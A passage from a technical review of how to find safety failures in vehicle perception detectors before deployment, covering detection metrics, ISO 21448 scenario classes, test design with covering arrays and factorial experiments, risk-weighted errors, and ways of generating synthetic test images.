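# Finding Safety Failures in Perception Systems Before Deployment: Methods and Limits of Testing with Synthesised Inputs

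## Perception failures and the case for finding them before deployment

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that turns sensor readings into a description of what is around it. In a self-driving car, the readings come from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses); a drone or an industrial saw may have only a camera. Most perception systems are built around a detector, a machine-learning model that marks each object it finds in the sensor data with a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The planning and braking software relies on those boxes. If the detector misses an object, its output is the same as if the object were not there. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the term "silent failures" for cases in which a detector confidently returns nothing although objects are present.

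Developers want to find these failures in testing rather than in traffic. They usually test on recorded footage, and a growing body of research adds synthetic test images, which a simulator, a corruption filter or a generative model has made or altered to test a detector. Testers can use these images to target situations they expect to be hard. A stress test uses inputs chosen for their difficulty instead of inputs sampled as they occur in use, so its failure rate does not estimate the failure rate on the road.

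### What a detector reports and how testers score it

Suppose a car's camera captures a city street at dusk with three pedestrians: an adult on the pavement, a child half hidden behind a car parked at the kerb, and a man in a dark coat outside the light of the street lamps. The detector returns four boxes. One is labelled "car", with confidence 0.94. The other three are labelled "pedestrian", with confidence 0.77 for the adult, 0.41 for a litter bin, and 0.32 for the child. The detector returns no box for the man in the coat.

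*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how YOLO, a widely used detector, produces such a list. YOLO divides the image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes with confidence scores and a class. Many of these boxes cover the same object, so a final step removes the redundant ones.

The vehicle's software acts only on boxes above a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it keeps the boxes for the parked car and the adult but discards the child's. The child becomes a missed detection (a false negative), which is an object that is present but not reported. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps the child's box but also the litter bin's, a false detection (a false positive) that might make the car brake for no reason. The man in the coat is missed at every threshold.

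To decide whether a detector's box has found its object, testers compare it with the true box, which a human annotator has usually drawn. The common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the child is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is then 0.6, which is above the commonly required 0.5. If the detector's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU falls to one third, and the result counts as two errors, a false detection for the stray box and a missed detection for the child. Some lidar benchmarks instead measure the distance between the centres of the two boxes.

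Average precision (AP) condenses all this into one number per class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. The scorer ranks the boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and notes precision each time recall rises. AP is the area under the resulting curve. In the street scene, the adult comes first (precision 1, recall 1/3), then the bin, then the child (precision 2/3, recall 2/3), and the man is not on the list. The AP for pedestrians is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. The mean AP over all classes is called mean average precision (mAP), and it is the main figure in most published comparisons. Because AP covers every confidence threshold and a vehicle in traffic uses only one, AP does not give the rate at which that vehicle will miss people.

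### How a high average hides a group

A test set might contain 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 use wheelchairs. A detector that finds 950 of the 980 people on foot and one of the 20 in wheelchairs has a recall of 95.1%. If it had found all 20 wheelchair users, its recall would have been 97%. The overall figure therefore hides the detector's failure to find almost all wheelchair users.

Real benchmarks show the same effect, sometimes by design. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, since updated) scored detectors on all 18 annotated classes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The standard nuScenes benchmark leaves out strollers and merges children, police officers and construction workers with adults into a single "pedestrian" class, which adults dominate. CCF, a 2026 detector that combines camera and lidar, scored 79.8 mAP on the common classes,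 9.2 on the rare ones and 47.1 across all classes.

Those low figures reflect misclassified objects as well as missed ones. A child whom the detector labels "adult" counts against the AP for children, although a car would presumably brake for either. Ma and colleagues consider that error far less serious than a missed detection, and devised a second score that gives partial credit for it. In one of their experiments, the lidar detector CenterPoint scored 3.5 on rare classes by itself, but 73.6 when they combined it with perfect two-dimensional boxes and labels in place of a camera detector's output. CenterPoint had evidently located many of the rare objects but mislabelled them or buried them among false detections. A low AP for a group is therefore a reason to look closer and count the misses.

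Groups can also be much finer than a class. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) tested detectors on generated street scenes with two cars, varying the cars' position, angle, colour and size. In one pair of images, a small detector, YOLOv5n, gave a partly hidden blue car a probability of 32%, which dropped to 0% when slightly more of the car was hidden. Because one such pair could be an accident of the particular image, the study generated each scene nine times from different random seeds and looked for scenes on which a detector did badly across the nine images. A systematic failure is a describable group of inputs, like these, on which the detector fails consistently.

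The consistency of misses matters because an obstacle appears in many successive frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a single missed frame may briefly delay braking, which harder braking can make up for, while a miss that persists during the approach can end in a collision. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent one-in-twenty chance of a miss, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about 6 in 10 billion billion. But if the car has an unusual shape that the detector does not recognise, that one cause can produce all fourteen misses.

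### Operating conditions and the four classes of scenario

Whether a failure matters also depends on where and how often it will arise. Engineers start from the system's operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, light, speeds and objects it is meant to handle. A shuttle meant for a fenced campus in daylight does not need to recognise pedestrians on a motorway at night, so failing a test under those conditions would not be a defect in the product as specified.

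The operational profile records how often each operating condition occurs in use. Two cities can have the same operating conditions but different profiles, for example if one has snow on two days a year and the other has it for three months. Engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the same weakness in snow carries different risks in the two cities.

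A third term, "triggering condition", means a circumstance that brings out a weakness in the system and can lead to harm. In the street scene, the man's dark coat and the poor light might together be the triggering condition, and the weakness is the detector's poor performance on people who barely stand out from their background. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count the missed object itself as part of the condition, along with any other contributing factor, such as bad weather.

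The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) brings these terms together in ISO 21448, its road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous because the specification has a gap or the technology has a limit. A detector that misses the man in the dark coat may have no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. ISO is revising ISO 21448, and the second edition was a working draft in July 2026.

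The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas, and the table adds examples from the street scene.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult on a lit pavement; the team has tested this and the detector copes | Area 2: a person in dark clothes at dusk; the team knows that the detector misses such people |
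| **Unknown** | Area 4: a unicyclist; nobody has tried it, and the detector would cope | Area 3: a person carrying a mattress; nobody has tried it, and the detector would miss the person |

The aim is to reduce the risk from Areas 2 and 3, and in particular to make the unknown hazardous class as small as possible. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one when testers find it. The car is still as dangerous as before, and the risk falls only when the developer changes the system or restricts its use so that the scenario no longer arises.

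Research papers sometimes blur the distinction between unknown and known scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a tool that generates scene layouts, runs a navigation system through them in a simulator and labels a scenario Area 3 (unknown and unsafe) whenever the system breaks a safety limit. Strictly, a scenario leaves Area 3 once the tool flags it, because it is then known. The tool also assigns every layout without a violation to Area 1 (known and safe) based on the simulation alone.

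### The argument for synthesised hard inputs

Testers can use synthetic images to search Area 3 deliberately instead of waiting to encounter its scenarios in traffic.

1. Ordinary test sets lack rare conditions.
2. A generator can produce those conditions.
3. A failure on the synthetic input indicates a failure on the corresponding real one.
4. A developer who finds a failure early can repair it or avoid it.

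Ordinary test sets can easily miss rare conditions. If a condition appears in one frame out of 100,000, a test set of 10,000 randomly drawn frames will probably not contain it, and collecting ten examples would take about a million frames. Combinations of conditions are rarer still. Boreiko and colleagues used generated scenes because real test images do not cover attribute combinations that are possible but very rare. The usual artificial corruptions do not fill this gap either. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (2026) gives the example of a camera that stops a saw when a hand approaches the blade. Standard robustness tests add noise or blur to the image, but the things that matter in a workshop are gloves, sawdust and glare on metal.

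A detector's weakness in a hard condition can go unnoticed even when the test set contains many examples of that condition, if nobody scores it separately. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that find vehicles in aerial images. DOTAv2, one of the three public datasets it used, overrepresents sunny, urban scenes, yet urban and industrial scenes were recurrent weak spots across detectors and training sets.

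There is plenty of evidence for the second premise as far as generating images goes. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a model that generates matching camera and lidar data for events as unlikely as a tornado or an elephant on the road. A spokeswoman told the trade outlet TTNews that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never observed. On a smaller scale, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, kept the pixels of a photographed car and used an image generator to redraw everything around it, with text prompts that specified fog, glare, snow or night. They also steered the generator towards images that the detector would get wrong, but only 6.58% of the generated images caused a detection failure, which would match five of the 76 car images they analysed for realism. The argument needs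 generated conditions that make the detector fail, because a rare condition that the detector handles correctly gives developers nothing to repair.

The third premise matters most, because a detector may fail on something that exists only in the synthetic image. Some of the pictures that Zarei and colleagues generated contained uneven road markings or unnatural text and objects. Under ISO 21448, a circumstance remains a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can trigger the reaction in question. A failure on a synthetic image keeps that status until there is evidence of transfer, the degree to which results on synthetic images hold on real ones.

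On the fourth premise, ISO lists several responses to a known weakness. The developer can modify the system, restrict its function (such as by ruling out operation in heavy fog) or have it hand over authority to the driver. The most obvious modification for a detector is retraining. Panev and colleagues added real images of the weak scene types, about 2,000 for each, to training sets of between 28,000 and 147,000 images, and report gains of up to 13% in AP at an IoU of 0.5. Such a change requires computing time and labelling before release, but after release it may require a recall of vehicles already in service.

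The four premises imply that testing with synthesised hard inputs can find some risks before deployment. Finding one real, repairable failure is enough to establish this for a given detector, so the premises need not hold in every case. The third premise, for example, may fail for many synthetic images as long as testers can recognise some for which it holds.

A stronger conclusion often accompanies the modest one, namely that little risk remains if the search finds nothing more. This is a claim about failures that nobody has found, which the four premises don't cover. An empty result could mean that the detector has no weaknesses left, but it could equally mean that the generator cannot produce the image that would expose one, or that the search never tried that image. To conclude that little risk remains, a developer needs further premises: that the generator can depict the conditions that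 matter, including those nobody thought to list; that the search was thorough enough to have found a serious weakness if there was one; and that any failures it missed are rare enough, or harmless enough, under the operational profile. If the detector has been repaired, the developer also needs the premise that the latest version has no new weaknesses.

According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to show before release that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, meaning the risk left after testing and repair, meets acceptance criteria they have defined. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no metric for how many of these scenarios there are or how probable they are. The paper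 also notes that scenario-based testing cannot model the real world completely, so any estimate of residual risk has to be based on an incomplete list of scenarios.

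## Deciding what to test and what counts as a failure

To cover a detector's operating conditions, a tester first has to list them as factors, such as weather, each with a few levels. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) treats the operational design domain as the set of all combinations of these levels, each specifying one kind of scene. Its example for pedestrian detection includes time of day (6 a.m. to 6 p.m.), weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and distance to the pedestrian.

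For a car that has to cope with the street at dusk, the list might look like this:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Object | adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, cyclist |
| Distance | 10, 20, 40, 80 metres |
| Occlusion | none, a quarter, half, three quarters |
| Light | daylight, low sun, dusk, night with street lamps |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Background | plain wall, parked cars, shop windows, trees |
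| Clothing | dark, light, patterned, reflective |
| Position | pavement, kerb, lane ahead, next lane |

Eight factors with four levels each give 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. Boreiko and colleagues generated nine images per scene, and at nine images per combination the test would need 589,824 images. The tester can exclude combinations that cannot occur, such as low sun in dense fog, but most remain.

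The list may also be too short. ISO 21448 offers a list of scenario factors as a starting point, but experts have to add to it. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch et al., 2023) checked one such expert list against lidar recordings, most of them from European highways. Two experts had named six factors, including occlusion, reflection and weather, as causes of missed detections. The researchers built a statistical model from these factors and asked the experts to explain the scenes that were improbable under the model. The experts had overlooked traffic density. Adding it cut the number of improbable scenes for missed detections by about a quarter. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the list may still be incomplete after several such rounds.

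### Testing every pair of levels

A covering array is a much shorter list of test cases in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. With *t* = 2, the list must include every pair of levels from different factors. Eight factors with four levels each form 28 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so there are 448 pairs of levels to cover. One scene covers 28 of them, and 32 well-chosen scenes cover all 448 exactly twice, so the tester needs 32 scenes instead of 65,536.

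The case for stopping at pairs comes from experience with other systems. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) cites empirical research showing that in many types of system, errors appear only when a small number of factors interact. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) considers covering arrays a good fit for neural-network detectors too, but warns that a fault may require more than *t* factors to interact, and recommends adding other methods such as random sampling.

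The warning applies to the 32 scenes because they can include at most half of the eight factors' 3,584 combinations of three levels, and at most an eighth of the combinations of four. The detector might miss a child only when the child is half hidden, at dusk and in front of parked cars, and the pairwise list probably doesn't include that combination. Such failures are a realistic concern, since *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) used generated images to find classifier failures on rare combinations of properties.

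A list of 256 images can cover every triple, which is still practical if a generator makes the images. Engineers can also test some factors more thoroughly than others. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a method called k-projection coverage, which uses domain expertise to limit the number of combinations. In the street example, an engineer might test all 64 combinations of light, clothing and background, because together they determine how much a person stands out, and cover only pairs elsewhere.

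### Measuring the influence of each factor

A fractional factorial design is meant to measure how much each factor affects the result, whereas a covering array is meant to expose failures. The factorial design usually gives each factor only two levels, such as day and night. Eight factors then have 256 combinations, and the tester runs a balanced fraction of them. NIST's *Fractional factorial design specifications and design resolution*, part of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, lists eight-factor designs with 16, 32 and 64 runs.

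Using fewer runs causes aliasing, which means that the design cannot separate certain effects. Suppose the tester numbers the factors 1 light, 2 clothing, 3 distance, 4 occlusion, 5 weather, 6 background, 7 object and 8 position. In NIST's 32-run design, the levels of factors 3, 4 and 5 determine the level of factor 6. Distance and occlusion are therefore at the same level, both "high" or both "low", in exactly the images where weather and background are at the same level as each other. If the detector does worse on these images, the tester cannot tell which pair is responsible.

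Of the 28 two-factor interactions in this design, 15 overlap with one another in this way. The other 13 all involve factor 1 or 2, so a tester who suspects light and clothing has good reason to assign them to those two factors. The 64-run design separates all two-factor interactions from each other, though some still overlap with three-factor interactions. In *Alternatives to resolution IV screening designs in 16 runs*, Jones and Montgomery (2010) note that the standard 16-run designs for six to eight factors confound two-factor interactions completely, so experimenters frequently have to add runs. They propose 16-run alternatives without complete confounding.

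Two levels also leave gaps between them. A design with pedestrians at 10 and 80 metres contains no image of one at 40 metres.

### Synthetic Designed Experiments

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies this approach to generated images. The tester makes a small, structured set of images, runs the model on them and records each image's loss, a number that grows with the model's error. For each factor, an analysis of variance groups the losses by level and calculates the F statistic, which is the variation between the group averages divided by the variation within the groups. An F near 1 means that the factor makes no more difference than chance. A large F for a factor that should be irrelevant, such as the background, suggests that the model has learned a shortcut.

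Sarkar tried this on models with flaws planted in their training data. The first model classified simple shapes. In its 30,000 training images, horizontal position revealed the shape, and only 5 of 40 orientations appeared. The analysis flagged both orientation (F = 45.9) and horizontal position (F = 2.1). Training on images chosen to fix the two flaws raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, but training on the same number of images drawn at random from the full, balanced range reached 82.4%. The second model, which labelled the pixels of computer-drawn scenes, was trained only on plain backgrounds, and the analysis identified background complexity as the dominant factor (F = 89.8).

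In the third experiment, Sarkar altered an image generator so that changing the drawing style also changed the size of the object. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A tester who did not know about the fault would have attributed too much of the effect to style.

These are toy problems, with no object detector or photorealistic generator. They also don't test whether the method works with as few images as it is meant to need. The design calls for as few as 8 images for five factors, but Sarkar ran the analyses on 5,000 and 400 balanced images. The paper also describes the 8-run design as resolution IV, in which no single factor's effect overlaps with a two-factor interaction, but NIST lists it as resolution III. Such overlaps do occur in resolution III designs, so a failure caused by two factors together could look like the effect of a third.

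The analysis also considers only one factor at a time, which limits what it can find. Suppose a detector misses people only when they wear dark clothes against a dark background or light clothes against a bright one. It then misses half of the people in each clothing group and half of those against each background, so neither factor seems to matter on its own, although together they determine every miss. To find this failure, the tester must also analyse the interaction between the two factors, using a design that includes all four combinations and does not alias that interaction with another.

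### Why some misses matter more than others

All these designs, like the usual metrics, count every miss equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

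Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, weight errors by their consequences. Their risk function ρ(s, ε) gives the risk of making perception error ε in situation s. To compute it, they replace the detector with a simple model of how often it errs in each situation, work out how the controller would respond and what would happen next, and add up the costs. They can use the average cost or, to be cautious, the average over only the worst outcomes. The importance of perceiving correctly in a situation is then

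w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0),

that is, the risk with the worst possible error minus the risk with no error. If the probability of a collision is 0.95 with a miss and 0.90 without, detection hardly helps and the weight is 0.05. If the figures are 0.60 and 0.10, the weight is 0.50, although the situation is less dangerous overall.

Corso and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated aircraft that looks for other aircraft with a camera and climbs or descends to avoid them. The weight was highest when there was just enough time to avoid a collision and low when a collision was inevitable. They trained a baseline detector on 10,000 simulated images with the other aircraft placed uniformly across the field of view, and compared it with detectors trained with the risk function. They tested the detectors on 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 metres vertically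 and 100 horizontally) if the aircraft did nothing. Choosing training images by weight reduced near collisions by 33%. Adding risk to the training objective as well brought the reduction to 37%.

Those are relative gains in a simulator, and Corso and colleagues say that their method provides no safety guarantee. They also assume that false detections affect efficiency but not collision risk. That assumption is harder to defend on a road, where a car that brakes for a false detection could be hit from behind. The weighting suggests testing more images of situations where a detection would still change the outcome. Full risk also depends on how often each situation arises in use.

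### Good scores and bad driving

A perception system can score well on standard metrics even when its errors are dangerous. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such cases in five simulated driving scenarios with two motion planners, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. They fed the planners object lists with deliberate errors instead of running a detector on images. The search first hid one vehicle completely to see whether this caused a collision, then looked for the shortest disappearance that still caused one. Finally, it restored as many of the missing detections as it could, with small position and angle errors, without preventing the collision.

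Most of the resulting error sequences scored higher than 99% of the scores that BEVFusion, a strong camera-and-lidar detector, achieves on nuScenes. In a left turn across traffic, the errors that led to a collision were only one missed detection and an average position error of 12 centimetres across 383 correct detections.

The risk from such errors depends on how often they occur. The sequences were fairly likely under a statistical model of BEVFusion's errors, but the planners had no collisions in 100 random samples from that model in each scenario. Small random changes to the sequences also often removed the collision, so the dangerous cases are isolated. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability of such errors is above or below a given safety limit.

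Later work has tried to make the score reflect the consequences of errors. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a metric that penalises a predicted box if it doesn't cover the object as seen from the vehicle, or if it places the object too far away. In simulation, the correlation with collision rate was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a combined score that included their metric. They also trained an end-to-end driving model to locate the near side of objects more accurately, which cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

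Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake for an object it has missed. If the object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / 2(R − Δv·t),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. A car approaching a standing pedestrian at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, needs 2.7 m/s² if it detects the person at 40 metres and 6.2 m/s² at 20 metres. The study rates the first as moderate and the second as imminent danger. On two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error.

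Even the errors above the threshold need checking, because the calculation ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to pick out candidates for review, not to certify safety.

Testers can also use the planner itself to find where an object would matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the ground and record where it would change the planner's action. They use the resulting map to decide which parts of a camera image to process at high resolution, but a tester could use it to decide where to place objects in synthetic scenes. The map is uninformative when the car is already braking as hard as it can, because no additional object changes the action.

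Any such weighting depends on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared lower-compute and higher-compute detection in 1,440 driving situations. For one published planner, a car-following model, the choice of detection changed the safety loss in only 5 situations. The choice mattered more for another planner, and in 44% of the situations where it changed that planner's safety loss, higher-compute detection made the loss worse. A missed detection that is harmless with today's planner may therefore become dangerous if a software update changes the planner.

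### Choices to fix before testing

The number of failures a test reports depends on several definitions. The tester should set these definitions before seeing the results, because it is easy to adjust them afterwards until a failure disappears.

The test should use the same confidence threshold as the vehicle, since this determines whether the half-hidden child in the street scene counts as found. Applying one threshold to several detectors does not make them comparable. Kaul and colleagues applied 0.1 to three detectors and note that it represents a different balance of misses and false detections for each. The rule for matching boxes to objects also affects what counts as a miss. They allowed 2 metres between centres, so a box 2.1 metres off was a miss even if a planner could have handled the error.

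The minimum object size should follow from the distance at which the car has to react. At 14 metres per second, with a 0.3-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 29 metres to stop. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall is 38 pixels high at that distance. A test that ignores objects under 50 pixels would leave out children close enough that the car should already be braking.

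Single frames are enough to find conditions in which the detector is weak, but a vehicle's tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. Sadeghi and colleagues' tracker kept an object for one second after its last detection, so at ten frames per second it could bridge nine missed frames. A sequence test should record position errors as well as longer gaps, because the left-turn collision involved only a single missed detection, together with many slightly misplaced boxes.

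The tester also has to choose between testing the detector alone and testing the whole vehicle, where a failure is a collision or another broken driving rule. Vehicle-level tests show whether the planner can compensate for the detector's errors, but they can also hide a weakness, for instance when the car happens to brake for something else. It makes sense to search for failures at detector level first, because those tests need fewer resources and their results still apply if the planner changes, and then to test those failures on the whole system to rank them by harm.

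Finally, the tester needs a miss rate above which a group counts as a systematic failure. Moustafa and colleagues use such a limit to define a triggering condition, which is a set of inputs on which the probability of error exceeds the limit. They also distinguish a confirmed performance gap from a data gap, where there are too few images to tell. If the limit is 10%, it takes 29 independent images without a miss to rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Nine are too few, because a detector that misses 20% of such objects would still pass all nine 13% of the time.

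Chance can also create apparent failures. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% will miss three or more out of nine about 5% of the time, so about five in 100 such groups would look like systematic failures. Sarkar applies a stricter significance test when there are several factors. A tester using synthetic images can also generate a new set for each suspicious group and count the misses again.

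## Making test images under controlled conditions

Suppose a test plan includes a child at dusk, 20 metres away and half hidden by a parked car. The tester needs an image of this scene and a correct bounding box around the child. Testers can make such an image in five main ways.

| Method | What the tester controls | Where the label comes from | Cost | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption filter | noise, blur, brightness, simple rain or fog | the original photograph's annotation | almost nothing | the effect ignores the scene, such as fog that is equally thick at every distance |
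| 3D simulator | every object, the camera and the light | the scene's geometry, so it is exact | labour to build objects and streets | an artificial look |
| Text-to-image generation | whatever a sentence can describe | the prompt, which gives a class but no box | seconds of computing per image | wrong colour, angle or object |
| Inpainting into a photograph | the object's kind, place and size | the area the tester marked | seconds of computing, plus checking by hand | no object, or one that does not fit its box |
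| Generative driving simulator | road layout, traffic, route, weather | the boxes that steered the generation | very large to train, and fast processors to run | objects that vanish, change shape or have no label |

### Filters and 3D simulators

A corruption filter changes the pixels of an existing photograph without moving anything in the scene, so the original labels, such as a bounding box around a child, still apply. But a filter that works on pixels alone has no information about distance, so it may add as much fog to a child 20 metres away as to houses 100 metres away. It also leaves out effects like headlights reflecting off a wet road.

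In an experiment at the chipmaker Nvidia, Ren, Lu and colleagues (*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, 2025) trained a lane detector on real video clips alone, with filtered clips added, and with generated clips added. On real rainy clips, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.458 with no additions, 0.483 with the filtered clips and 0.506 with the generated ones. This is only indirect evidence about testing, but it fits the idea that generated rain is closer to real rain than filtered rain is.

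A 3D simulator draws the scene from digital models of the street, the car and the child. It can calculate the child's bounding box exactly, and how much of the child the car hides. But somebody has to build all those models. The images also look different from camera images, so a detector may fail because of the rendering rather than the dusk.

Some developers avoid the modelling work by reconstructing a 3D scene from the recording of a real drive. These scenes look like photographs as long as the simulated car stays near the recorded route. Waymo points out that the picture breaks down if the car strays too far, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. Ren and colleagues add that reconstruction cannot produce entirely new scenes and has limited ability to model extreme weather or changes in lighting.

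### How a diffusion model generates and inpaints

Most of the newer methods use a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, describe how this works in a driving model from the British company Wayve. During training, the engineers mix a real image *x* with random noise *ε*:

x_τ = τx + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the clean image. The model receives the mixture and has to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Suppose one value in the image is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.1, and the correct prediction is 1.2. Moving the remaining three quarters of the way gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the original value.

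To generate a new image, the program starts without a real one:

1. It fills the frame with random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a different seed gives a different image.
2. The model receives the noise together with the tester's conditions, such as a text prompt, and predicts the direction towards a clean image.
3. The program moves the image a small step in that direction.
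4. It repeats the prediction and the step until no noise remains. GAIA-2 uses 50 steps.

Generating an image takes many steps because the same noise could have come from many different images, and the first prediction is a blurry average of them. The early steps set the rough layout and the later ones add detail.

Most such models work on a compressed version of the image. In GAIA-2, each cell of this version covers 32 by 32 pixels. A child 38 pixels high is little more than one cell tall, so small, distant figures may be hard to depict accurately.

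The model does not always follow its conditions closely. The usual remedy, called guidance, makes two predictions at each step, one with the conditions and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Russell and colleagues leave guidance off by default but turn it on for difficult scenes, such as rare events and unusual arrangements of vehicles. Testers often want these scenes, so they have particular reason to check that the images match the conditions.

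Inpainting changes only part of an image. The tester marks an area, and the program fills that area with noise and then removes the noise as before. The rest of the photograph guides the result, so a new object's lighting tends to match its surroundings. In outpainting, the program keeps the object and generates everything around it.

Testers can also add a moderate amount of noise to a whole photograph and remove it under a new condition, such as "night", which changes the light but largely preserves the street layout. GAIA-2 can use this method to turn one recorded drive into sunny, rainy and snowy versions, and the original bounding boxes should still roughly fit.

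### From text prompts to placed cars

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* introduced PromptAttack, which turns each combination of levels in a test plan into a text prompt. It tests classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, so it needs no bounding boxes. In the main experiment, the prompts described a minivan by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. The researchers used a covering array to reduce these to 1,230 while keeping every combination of three levels, then generated 16 images for each with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

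For example, PromptAttack found that classifiers sometimes mistook orange minivans for snowploughs in images generated from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25% of these images as snowploughs, while the newer ConvNeXt-B mislabelled only 1% of them this way. ConvNeXt-B's low rate is indirect evidence that the images did show minivans.

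The researchers also tried the attributes one at a time on a third classifier, ViT-B/16. Snowy weather alone caused 3% of the images to be labelled as snowploughs, while small size, orange paint and a forest background each caused none. All four together caused 30% to be mislabelled this way, so a test that varied one attribute at a time would have missed almost all of these errors. The researchers suggest that snowploughs are more often orange than minivans are and more often appear in snowy forests, and that a rear view hides the plough.

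The label is less certain than with a filter or a simulator, because the generator may not draw what the prompt describes. In a separate check, the researchers requested cars of a given type and colour in front of a given background, then scored the images with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. The requested combination was the best fit for about 89% of the images. The rest could distort the result, since a classifier that correctly labels a snowplough the generator drew by mistake would be marked wrong. PromptAttack therefore ranks groups by the median score of their images, which a few bad images barely affect.

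Text is also a poor way to specify geometry. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for a blue sports car, turned by 50 degrees, on a grey background. The cars came out at inconsistent angles and partly cut off, and in one image the generator mixed up the colours of the car and the background.

SCROD (segment, control, rotate, outpaint, detect) solves this by using a different model for each property. It starts from a side-view photograph of a car. The times are for one image on an A100, a data-centre processor.

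1. A segmentation model cuts the car out of the photograph (4 seconds).
2. A generator repaints the car in the chosen colour, using the outlines of the original as a guide (20 seconds).
3. A further model draws the car from a different angle (2 seconds), and an upscaler sharpens the result (19 seconds).
4. Ordinary image editing shrinks the car and puts it in place.
5. An outpainting model generates the background, unless the tester prefers a plain colour (5 seconds).

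The tester chooses the car's position and size, so the correct bounding box can be worked out from the cut-out. This control exposed very narrow failures. FasterRCNN2, a version of the widely used Faster R-CNN detector, labelled the car as an aeroplane in every image of a small sports car turned by 50 degrees on a grey background. The larger detector YOLOv5x6 made no errors on the same group of images. In one example, making the car somewhat larger and the background black removed FasterRCNN2's error.

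A typical defect of SCROD is what its developers call over-generation. The outpainting model sometimes extends the car beyond its outline into a bigger vehicle, so the ground-truth box is too small for it. Retraining the model on street photographs helped. But SCROD could place only one car, in the centre of the scene, and the outpainting model had no information about where the road should be, so some images showed cars driving on trees or on the sea.

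### BEV2EGO

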